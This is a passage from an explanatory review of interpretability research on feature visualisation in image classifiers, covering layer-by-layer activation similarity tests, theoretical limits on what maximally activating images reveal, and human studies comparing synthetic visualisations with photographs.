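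The reply is that a network can be sensitive to a pattern without needing it for ordinary photographs. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recalls a result by Srinivas and Fleuret from 2021, that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The simplest way is to add the same function g(x) to every logit. The softmax then gives

exp(a_i + g) / Σ_j exp(a_j + g) = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j),

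so every probability stays the same on every image. But an image optimised for the "husky" logit now also shows whatever raises g, which could be a picture of a teapot. This construction doesn't affect images optimised for probabilities or for differences between logits, which is a point in favour of those objectives.

Such a network is possible, but ordinary training may not produce one. Adversarial training can weaken a network's response to differences between real photographs as well as its off-manifold sensitivity, so the robust ResNet-50's 18-point loss of accuracy does not show that the off-manifold sensitivity was useful. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, off-manifold sensitivity dropped a long way while networks remained accurate, and accuracy fell steeply when on-manifold sensitivity later fell. Much of the off-manifold sensitivity was apparently unnecessary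 for classifying photographs, at least for small images and one architecture.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made recognisable pictures with standard CLIP models that had no adversarial training. They wrote each image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and optimised all the layers together, with random shifts and added noise. Broad shapes then grow faster than fine noise, as they do with the weighted Fourier coefficients. The finished images had roughly the frequency spectrum of photographs. When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. Both kinds of image match the text according to CLIP, so the noise accurately shows one thing the model responds to, but whether a researcher gets noise or a recognisable picture depends on the search method.

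## Whether the network processes these images as it does photographs

An optimised image and a photograph can produce the same logit by exciting different units in earlier layers. When this happens, the image is a poor guide to how the network processes photographs, however high the logit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared activations for optimised images and photographs layer by layer and found little agreement until late in the network. They also proved that the images that excite a unit most and least guarantee almost nothing about its response to other images.

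### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested Inception-V1, an early ImageNet classifier. They visualised its class logits because there is no doubt about what those units should detect. They picked 10 classes at random and made 10 visualisations for each, using the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues with its usual random transformations. If the network processes a crocodile visualisation as it does photographs of crocodiles, both should excite roughly the same units in every earlier layer.

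They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the n units of a layer by activation for each image and compares the two rankings. If d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For example, suppose one crocodile photograph gives four units activations of (8, 3, 1, 0) and another gives (20, 5, 2, 1). The units rank in the same order, so ρ is 1, although the second photograph excites every unit more. If the visualisation gives (0, 40, 3, 90), the first-ranked and last-ranked units swap places, so ρ is −0.8. Because ρ depends only on the order, a visualisation doesn't fail this test just by exciting all the units more strongly than a photograph does.

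Unrelated photographs also have something in common, since some units respond to almost any picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results in each layer:

normalised similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. The normalised similarity is 1 when the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 when it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. If s_same is 0.30, s_diff is 0.20 and s_vis is 0.22, the normalised similarity is 0.2.

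Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest holds 802,816 values. Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the test covered only ten classes and a fraction of the possible pairs. It left out photographs the network misclassified.

The normalised similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, the activations for photographs of crocodiles were as similar to those for photographs of pizza as to those for the crocodile visualisation. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some rise there is unavoidable, because the program optimises the image for a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can still come from different activations in earlier layers.

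### How much a similarity of zero means

A normalised similarity of 0 does not mean that the activations are uncorrelated. How much this matters depends on how far apart the two photographic baselines are, but Geirhos and colleagues show the raw correlations only as curves.

The gap between the baselines may well be small in the early layers. The 802,816 values in the largest layer are 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so the test compares activations position by position. Two photographs of crocodiles rarely have edges in the same places, so their early activations may be hardly more alike than those of a crocodile and a pizza. If s_same were 0.21 and s_diff 0.19, a visualisation at 0.19 would score 0, even though its similarity would be only 0.02 lower than a second crocodile's. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven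 layers, but this removes only the most extreme cases. The result is therefore more informative for the middle layers, where photographs of one class presumably have more in common.

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations fail simply because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the photographic baselines on ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same classes, and on NINCO, which contains only things that belong to no ImageNet class. In both, except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class had much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did. They conclude that a simple shift in the data cannot explain the result, unless visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

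That exception is plausible. NINCO's pictures are photographs with ordinary edges, textures and frequency content, so they are unfamiliar only in subject. A stricter control would use pictures that look unnatural but clearly belong to the class, such as line drawings. If a drawing of a crocodile also scored near 0 for two thirds of the network, but the network still classified it correctly, a low score would be weaker evidence against a visualisation.

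### What the strongest and weakest images leave open

In the theoretical part, Geirhos and colleagues generously assume that a researcher has the exact images that give the unit's highest and lowest responses, and knows both values. They then ask how well the researcher can predict the unit's response to any other image. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong knowledge about the unit, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

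In a simple example, an image is a single brightness between 0 and 1. Plotted against brightness, each of two units' responses is a pair of straight lines, which meet at 0.1 for unit A and at 0.9 for unit B.

| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |

Both units have the same visualisations, a white image for the maximum and a black one for the minimum, but they respond differently at every brightness in between. Unit A responds to almost any light, while unit B needs an image that is nearly white. A researcher who has only the two visualisations must make the same prediction for both units. At a brightness of 0.5, a guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.44 for each, and any other guess is worse for one of them. Moving the bends in the lines closer to the ends brings the unavoidable error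 arbitrarily close to half the range. Both functions are simple enough for a network with two ReLU neurons to compute.

Geirhos and colleagues asked which further knowledge about the unit would help.

| What the researcher knows about the unit | Can they predict its response, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
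| It is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, or monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Unit B is convex, and so is a unit whose response equals the brightness. Both have the same extremes, but at a brightness of 0.9 Unit B responds with 0.10 and the other unit with 0.90. For convex functions, the error that Geirhos and colleagues prove unavoidable is a quarter of the range instead of half.

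A Lipschitz limit L means that the responses to two images can differ by at most L times the distance between the images. Units A and B both reach a slope of 9. If the researcher knew that the slope never exceeded 1, only a straight line would fit the two extremes, and the prediction would be exact. With many pixels, such a limit leaves many more possibilities, so it helps only with the easier question, and only if L is small.

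The affine case, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, is the most surprising, because such a unit could hardly be simpler. Take two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and the units

a(x) = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and b(x) = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99.

Units a and b both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), a is 0.99 and b is 0.01. Unit a depends almost entirely on the first pixel and unit b on the second, but the optimal image shows only the sign of each weight, because any positive weight, however small, eventually pushes its pixel to full brightness.

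In practice, the program usually stops long before it reaches the exact extremes. A short run of gradient ascent on an affine unit changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the images for a and b would look quite different. The theorem covers only the exact extremes, not everything a researcher could learn from an optimisation run. Geirhos and colleagues say that the argument extends to many variations, including using the photographs that most excite a unit, as long as the method does not rule out too many functions. The theory is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

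The guarantee also concerns the worst case in two respects. For every way of interpreting the visualisations, there is some unit for which it fails, but training may rarely produce that unit. The error is also the largest over all possible images, so a prediction that was right for every photograph but wrong for one patch of static would count as a failure. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They leave open how often ordinary training produces them, because finding out would require solving some large problems in learning theory. The theorem is therefore consistent with people sometimes predicting units better than chance from visualisations. It rules out a guarantee for units about which little is known, but visualisations may still be useful for the units that networks actually learn.

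Geirhos and colleagues deliberately altered networks, including an adversarially trained one, so that the networks' visualisations were misleading but their behaviour on photographs barely changed.

### Whether more linear units are easier to interpret

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from their visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 Inception-V1 units that had scores for how well people could interpret them. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that excite it strongly, ran 512 steps of gradient ascent, and measured the angle between successive gradients. A perfectly linear unit has a constant gradient, so the angle is zero.

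Units with smaller angles at the very start of the run tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). Over all 512 steps the correlation was −0.13, which could be due to chance (p = 0.23). A second measure, how far the whole run strays from a straight line between its first and last images, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02, p = 0.86).

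A correlation of −0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks. The evidence for this correlation is weaker than it looks from the p-value, because Geirhos and colleagues looked at many lengths of run and found the effect only for the shortest. They call the evidence preliminary. They propose training networks to be more linear and checking whether the networks' visualisations improve, which would be a much better test than comparing units within one network.

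### Replies to the similarity test

One reply is that a visualisation need not share its early activations with photographs. A person can recognise a crocodile in a photograph, a woodcut or a neon sign, although the edges and colours differ. If a unit responds to jaws and scales, it may not matter which edges make them up. Optimised images also often repeat a part in several places, which lowers a position-by-position correlation even if the network recognises every copy as usual.

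This defence is reasonable for the first few layers but less convincing two thirds of the way through a deep classifier, where units respond to much more than edges. If the program can raise the crocodile logit with an image whose middle-layer activations resemble those for a pizza about as much as those for a crocodile, a researcher should hesitate to read the image as a list of the features the network uses to recognise crocodiles.

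The test can also be criticised for covering only one old network, one visualisation method and ten classes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that other networks could give different results. In their 2024 conference poster, they nevertheless state flatly that visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence better supports the wording in their paper, which is that the results cast doubt on whether visualisations can do so.

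### A method that passes

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, ran a similar test on Inception-V1 with a new kind of visualisation. Their program starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for the image

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖],

where φ(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The first term exaggerates whatever excites the unit, and the second keeps the network's early processing close to that of the photograph. At each step, the program applies the same random crops to both images. Hamblin and colleagues tried a penalty on the pixels as well, but it left faint patterns all over the background. Their explanation is that a faint stripe hardly changes the pixel distance, while the early layers respond to it strongly.

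Hamblin and colleagues made accentuated versions of 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, at each of five values of λ. They then measured the Pearson correlation between the activations of pairs of images at each layer and averaged it over the pairs. Unlike Spearman's correlation, Pearson's uses the activations themselves and not just their order. The conventional visualisations again had low similarity to photographs through most of the network. The accentuated images were on average more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other, which they call "super-natural".

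The penalty was essential to this similarity. With λ = 0, the activations drifted towards those of conventional visualisations, even though the program still started from a photograph. With a very large λ, the similarity was excellent in early layers but worse in later ones, so an intermediate value worked best.

The method itself makes the images more likely to pass this test, because its objective rewards photograph-like activations in an early layer. Hamblin and colleagues avoided the most obvious circularity by leaving out the comparison between each accentuated image and its own starting photograph. Similarity in later layers is also more informative, because the penalty does not act on those layers directly.

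A "super-natural" score does not necessarily indicate realism, though. Suppose that a photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern typical of its class and an unrelated individual pattern, both with the same variance. Two photographs of the class then have a correlation of 0.50. Doubling the class pattern in one of them raises the correlation to 0.63, and multiplying that pattern by ten raises it to 0.70. The score keeps improving as the image becomes more extreme. The similarity test can therefore detect images that excite the wrong units, but not images that excite the right ones far too much.

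Accentuated images can also mislead while looking natural. When Hamblin and colleagues exaggerated the classes that a photograph of an iguana excites least, the program added features of a school bus. An observer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana, although the opposite was true. To prevent this, they show only the regions that already contributed to the unit's response in the original photograph.

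### What to expect from MACO, VITAL and diffusion models

The experiments on MACO, VITAL and diffusion models described earlier measured realism, recognition and activation, but these measurements do not establish how the intermediate layers process the images. Hamblin and colleagues tried MACO's fixed magnitudes in their own method, taking them from the starting photograph. They judged the results only by eye and found them slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier version.

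VITAL should do well, at least in the layers where Görgün and colleagues match its activations to those of photographs. The positions of the activations can differ, but they also differ between two photographs. Because the images are optimised to match photographs in these layers, a good result there would again be partly built in. The unmatched layers in between would provide a fairer test.

Whether the network processes a diffusion model's images as it does photographs depends on how well the sampling works. Zhou and colleagues define faithfulness as strong activation and interpretability as closeness to the natural image distribution, and neither definition covers the layers between the image and the unit. A perfect sample from their tilted distribution would be an image that could also occur among photographs, so there would be no reason to expect the network to process it differently.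 But the gradient that EnergyDPS adds during denoising could leave patterns that excite the unit but are too faint for a person to notice. The similarity test might reveal them.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (October 2026) describes a related result for models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers start from a white canvas and make sparse changes until its embedding resembles that of a chosen target, although people see nothing of the target in the picture. When they gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. They conclude that the two images do not simply lie on the same visual route to the target. However, the test compares only the final embedding, and a blend of two ordinary photographs may also match the target less well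 than either does alone, so the size of the drop is informative only when compared with the drop for pairs of photographs.

### Four claims a visualisation might support

Researchers can use the same picture to support claims of very different strength:

1. This pattern excites the unit.
2. Similar content excites the unit in photographs.
3. Nothing else excites it.
4. The model's decisions depend on this content.

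Showing that the pattern excites the unit takes little more than running the finished image through the network and measuring the activation, preferably alongside the activations for photographs. Even an image that looks like static can pass this test. The activation does not show how the network interprets the image, as Bladon and Bent caution about their face-area images.

To claim that similar content excites the unit in photographs, one has to look at photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found channels in standard networks that stay at zero for every image in ImageNet's training set, including 156 in ResNet-50. The visualisations of five such silent channels looked no different from those of five ordinary channels in the same layer. A rich and detailed picture can therefore belong to a unit that no training photograph excites. (Geirhos and colleagues suggest that silent units may contribute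 to the low similarity they measured, but this can hardly be true of Inception-V1, which has only 11 of them and no silent channels.)

The photographs should include some that excite the unit weakly, because the top photographs alone can seem to share a clear theme that disappears at lower activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divides the range between zero and a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and takes random photographs from each. Comparing photographs that differ only in the content also helps separate it from whatever usually accompanies it. A high score on the similarity test would make the claim more likely, but could not replace these checks.

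Showing that nothing else excites the unit is much harder. Units A and B had identical visualisations, but one of them also responded to almost every other image. A real example is the burrito channel in ResNet-50, which also responds to dogs, though a single picture of a burrito would not reveal this. Sampling random photographs from every interval of activation can at least put an upper limit on how common the exceptions are. If 300 random photographs that excite the unit all show the expected content, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such photographs show something else. This limit applies only to the kind of photographs sampled. For simple features, one can also construct the alternatives. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* does this by measuring responses to synthetic curves at many orientations.

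Whether the content affects the model's decisions depends on what happens after the unit responds. Activation maximisation uses only the part of the network that leads to the unit, but the unit's role also depends on where its output goes. Geirhos and colleagues cite an example from neuroscience, in which Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) studied a model whose units looked like edge detectors, but the units' outgoing connections showed that they distinguished convex from concave surfaces.

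Testing this claim requires an intervention. Researchers can remove the content from photographs and see whether the classification changes, or leave the photographs alone and set the unit's activation to zero. The two experiments can give different results, because other units may carry the same information. To test whether the content acts through this particular unit, researchers can remove the content from a photograph while holding the unit at its original value. If the classification then stays the same, the content probably affects it through the unit.

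The similarity test cannot show which features a unit depends on either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit responds only to the grass, but its visualisation shows realistic cows on grass. The image would pass the test, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualisation.

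This is also why Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration and for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. For example, Inception-V1 labelled a photograph of archery "chainsaw", and Hamblin and colleagues' accentuated version suggested that the network had treated the arrows' orange tips as a handle and their grey shafts as a blade. A researcher might never have thought of this without the accentuated version. To confirm it, they could repaint the tips in the original photograph and see whether the network still labels it "chainsaw".

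## Whether more realistic images help people predict a unit

A visualisation could look natural, excite the network's earlier layers much as photographs do, and still teach its viewer nothing. To find out what people learn from such images, researchers ask them to predict what a unit will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

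utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

People can often guess a network's behaviour without a picture, so their unaided accuracy has to be subtracted to measure how much a picture helps. If they are right 60% of the time without a picture and 67% with one, the picture improves their accuracy by 7 percentage points, however natural it looks.

Photographs that strongly excite a unit have so far helped people predict its responses at least as much as synthetic images have. MACO's images helped more than those of the older Fourier method, but it is unclear whether this was because they were more realistic.

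### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in the middle of a network. For a given channel of Inception-V1, participants saw nine images that strongly excite the channel, nine that strongly suppress it, and two new photographs, one of each kind. They had to choose which new photograph excites the channel more. The 18 reference images were either synthetic, made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet's validation set. A control condition had no reference images.

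Ten people familiar with such networks answered questions about 45 channels. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without this background, and included a condition with just one strongly activating image.

| Reference images | Experiment 1, 18 images | Experiment 2, 18 images | Experiment 2, one image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 92% | 91% | 73% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 72% | 64% |
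| None | near 50% | – | – |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. Synthetic images clearly helped, raising accuracy about 30 points above chance in the first experiment, but photographs raised it about 40. Participants were more confident with photographs and answered correctly 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than other participants. Channels chosen for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones, so an unlucky choice of channels doesn't explain the weaker result for synthetic images.

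Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped people more than the optimised images did. The comparison arguably favours photographs, because the correct answer was also a photograph, and both it and the reference photographs came from the 110, out of 50,000, that excite the channel most. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a fair reply, but the results apply only to photographs at the two extremes of activation, which the team chose deliberately to measure the best performance people could achieve.

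### Hiding part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic images could also object that this test ignores the images' main advantage, which is that they isolate what causes a response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. Someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how the response changes when part of the picture is hidden.

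Their program took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square of it with a plain colour. It tried every position and kept the two copies with the highest and lowest activation. Participants had to pick the copy that excites the channel more. The test covered 18 channels of Inception-V1, with 50 crowd workers for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also answered the questions, as experts.

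| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds together | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference image helped the crowd workers by 6 or 7 points, with no significant difference between them. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because two rules that require no knowledge of the channel each give 63%. One is to always choose the copy in which the photograph's main object is less hidden, and the other is to always choose the one in which the square covers the plainer area.

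The task is coarse, so it could miss a small advantage of synthetic images. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the square covers about a sixth of the area, so it may hide both a dog's eye and much of its face. Some pairs also differed little in activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. Still, a picture that isolated the cause of a unit's activation should have helped more than a photograph that shows the cause among other things, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of this.

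### Newer networks and harder questions

Both experiments used one old network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, including a ConvNeXt, two vision transformers and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They chose 84 units at random from each network, and 76,000 responses from crowd workers passed their quality checks.

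With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, and no newer network was easier to understand than Inception-V1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven networks they were tested on. The researchers left out the transformers because the usual method gave incoherent images, and the one alternative added so much noise that it amounted to a random search. The comparison therefore excludes the networks for which the Fourier method works worst.

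The synthetic images did worse even though the program accepted them only if they excited the unit at least as strongly as the strongest photograph in the dataset. Higher activation evidently didn't make up for whatever else they lacked.

People were also poor at judging whether their answers were right when they saw synthetic images. Confident answers were more often right than hesitant ones for almost every network when people saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images.

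In a further test on two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with reference photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. Seeing synthetic images of what excites a unit most therefore gave people almost no help in recognising photographs that still excite it more than about 99% of others do. Geirhos and colleagues had proved that a unit's extreme responses need not reveal its other responses, and people in this test failed in just this way on units that ordinary training had produced.

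### Why photographs are hard to beat, and what they cannot show

Photographs have several advantages in these tests. People have lifelong practice at seeing what photographs have in common, and having nine different ones makes it easier to ignore what varies. The photographs also come from the distribution on which the researcher wants predictions. Finally, searching the dataset finds real examples of whatever the unit responds to in practice, including things that a single synthetic image would miss.

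The photographs that most excite a unit cannot separate the feature that causes its response from features that usually accompany it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel point out that the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would probably show birds, which also have beaks and claws. Adding more photographs helps only slowly. If 95% of photographs with feathers also show a beak, the chance that nine of them all show both is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so most viewers would see no counterexample.

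The two-photograph task rarely reveals this mistake. If the test photographs show a parrot and a lorry, someone who believes that the unit detects beaks rather than feathers will still answer correctly. A pair that would reveal the mistake is a feather boa and a tortoise, which has a beak but no feathers. An accuracy of 92% therefore shows that people can recognise more photographs of the same kind, but not that they know what the unit responds to.

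### Automated judges

An automated version of the task gives some support to this reading. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that only compares how similar pictures look. It uses DreamSim, a model fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a test photograph q to a set of reference images E, with E⁺ for the exciting set and E⁻ for the suppressing set. If q⁺ is the more exciting test photograph and q⁻ the less exciting one, the program computes

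D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)].

For example, if q⁺ has similarities of 0.50 and 0.20 to the two sets and q⁻ has 0.25 and 0.30, D is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. A positive D means the choice is right, and a larger D means more confidence in it. The unit's score is the average confidence in the right choice over 20 pairs.

These scores have a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units, and random variation in the human answers limits the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. The 236 new participants did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

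The program uses no information about causes, yet it predicts almost perfectly which units people will find easy. People may therefore solve the task largely by matching appearances too. The correlation doesn't prove this, because someone who reasons about causes could succeed on the same units.

Because the program needs few resources, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They found that more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units. Most of this work used photographs to explain the units. An automated judge for the occlusion task would be more useful for testing whether synthetic images isolate causes.

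Other automated measures score the examples themselves. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) rates, among other things, how easy a common theme is to see in a unit's examples and whether they contain several distinct themes. Its user studies compared these ratings with human perception. But the nine photographs of birds have a very clear theme that is wrong for a unit that detects feathers.

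*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey brains, tests its interpretations of neurons on new images. A language model writes a short hypothesis about what excites a neuron, based on the 15 photographs that excite it most and the 15 that excite it least. An image generator then draws new pictures from prompts based on the hypothesis, and a computer model of the neurons predicts the responses. For more than 96% of the neurons, across two visual areas, the predicted response to the new pictures was above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs reached that level for only 10%.

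Photographs thus contain enough information for a good first hypothesis, at least for a language model. Because the pictures are new, the method could also separate features that usually occur together, for example by requesting a picture of feathers without a bird. But pictures can pass the 95th percentile without separating these features, since pictures of birds would probably also pass for a unit that detects feathers.

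### MACO's study with people

Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task to compare MACO with the Fourier method. They recruited 191 people online and randomly assigned each to see Fourier images, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or no images. The units were the logits for 19 ImageNet classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT). Each person answered 57 questions, one for every combination of class and network.

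In a pilot study, 42 people answered questions much like those in the 2021 experiment. Those who saw no images were still right 83% of the time. The square in the better copy often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, Fel and colleagues put this square on an object of another class or on a different part of the same object.

They dropped 17 people who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. They then compared the groups' log-odds of a right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), allowing for differences between people and between classes.

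| Images shown | Log-odds compared with no images | Log-odds compared with Fourier images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACO with mask | +0.69 | +0.43 |
| MACO without mask | +0.92 | +0.66 |

All four differences are significant, with standard errors of 0.13. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. If people are right 60% of the time without images, their odds are 1.5 to 1, and MACO's masked images would double them to 3 to 1, or 75%. Fel and colleagues show the actual accuracies only in a graph, so the 60% is an assumption taken from the 2021 experiment.

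The mask doesn't seem to have helped. People did slightly better without it, although that difference was not significant.

The Fourier images did not differ significantly from no images, and Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method does not. This overstates the case against the Fourier method, because the evidence that its images are useless is much weaker than the evidence that MACO's are better. The table implies that the Fourier images raised the log-odds by 0.26, which would take people from 60% to about 66%, nearly the same gain as the 7 points in the 2021 experiment. With a standard error of about 0.13, this effect would be borderline significant on its own, and it was not significant after Fel and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

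The study also doesn't show that MACO's advantage is greater for more modern networks. In the statistical model that Fel and colleagues chose, each kind of image helps equally on all three networks, but a model that let the benefit vary by network fitted about as well. People found the ViT hardest to predict, but the chosen model applies the same difference to people who saw no images, so the cause may be harder questions rather than less informative images.

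The exclusion of 17 participants is a smaller concern. Even if all 191 people had guessed at random, only about six should have scored low enough to be excluded. Some of the 17 probably misread the question, but others may have been misled by the pictures, and removing them would make the pictures seem more helpful than they were. Fel and colleagues do not say which groups the 17 were in.

The choice of units matters more. A class logit has a name, so a person who recognises a peacock in the visualisation only has to choose the copy that shows the peacock more clearly. Seeing the word "peacock" might have helped just as much. The 83% in the pilot also suggests that people can often guess what such a unit responds to from the photograph alone. On Inception-V1's inner channels, where the experimenters placed the squares in the same way, people without images scored only 60%. MACO's gain may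 not carry over to inner units, which often have no obvious name.

The study also had no group that saw photographs. It shows that MACO's images are better than the synthetic images that did worse than photographs in the earlier experiments, but not that they are better than photographs. The multiple-choice study by Görgün and colleagues, in which VITAL's images did best, also does not show whether those images are better than photographs.

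### Whether realism made the difference

MACO's images are more realistic than Fourier images and helped people more, but they also differ in other ways. In the ablation on FlexiViT, MACO's images also produced a higher logit. If the same was true of the three networks in the human study, participants may have benefited from seeing more clearly what excites the unit, rather than from the added realism. MACO's crops could also have helped, because they tend to produce large, distinct object parts. Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images are not necessarily effective explanations.

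The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the 2023 comparison gives somewhat cleaner evidence. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made its synthetic images by the same procedure as for the ordinary ResNet-50, with the same minimum activation relative to photographs. People predicted its units significantly better from these images than they predicted the ordinary network's units from theirs. The networks mostly differed little when people saw photographs, so the adversarially trained network's units were probably not just easier to understand. Since adversarially trained networks tend to give more recognisable images, this suggests that recognisable images do help. But the researchers did not measure realism, and the two sets of units belong to different networks. Photographs still helped people far more than the synthetic images did.

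None of these experiments varies realism alone while holding activation fixed. The comparison of EnergyDPS with other methods did match activations, but its raters judged how clear the images were and made no predictions about the unit. A proper test would make several sets of images for each of a group of inner units, with equal activation but different degrees of realism. Some participants would see these images, others photographs or nothing, and all would do the occlusion task.

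Whether realism helps might well depend on the task. A more realistic image for the feather unit would probably show the whole bird. This would help people pick out another photograph of a bird, but it could mislead them about whether hiding the beak or the wing lowers the activation more.
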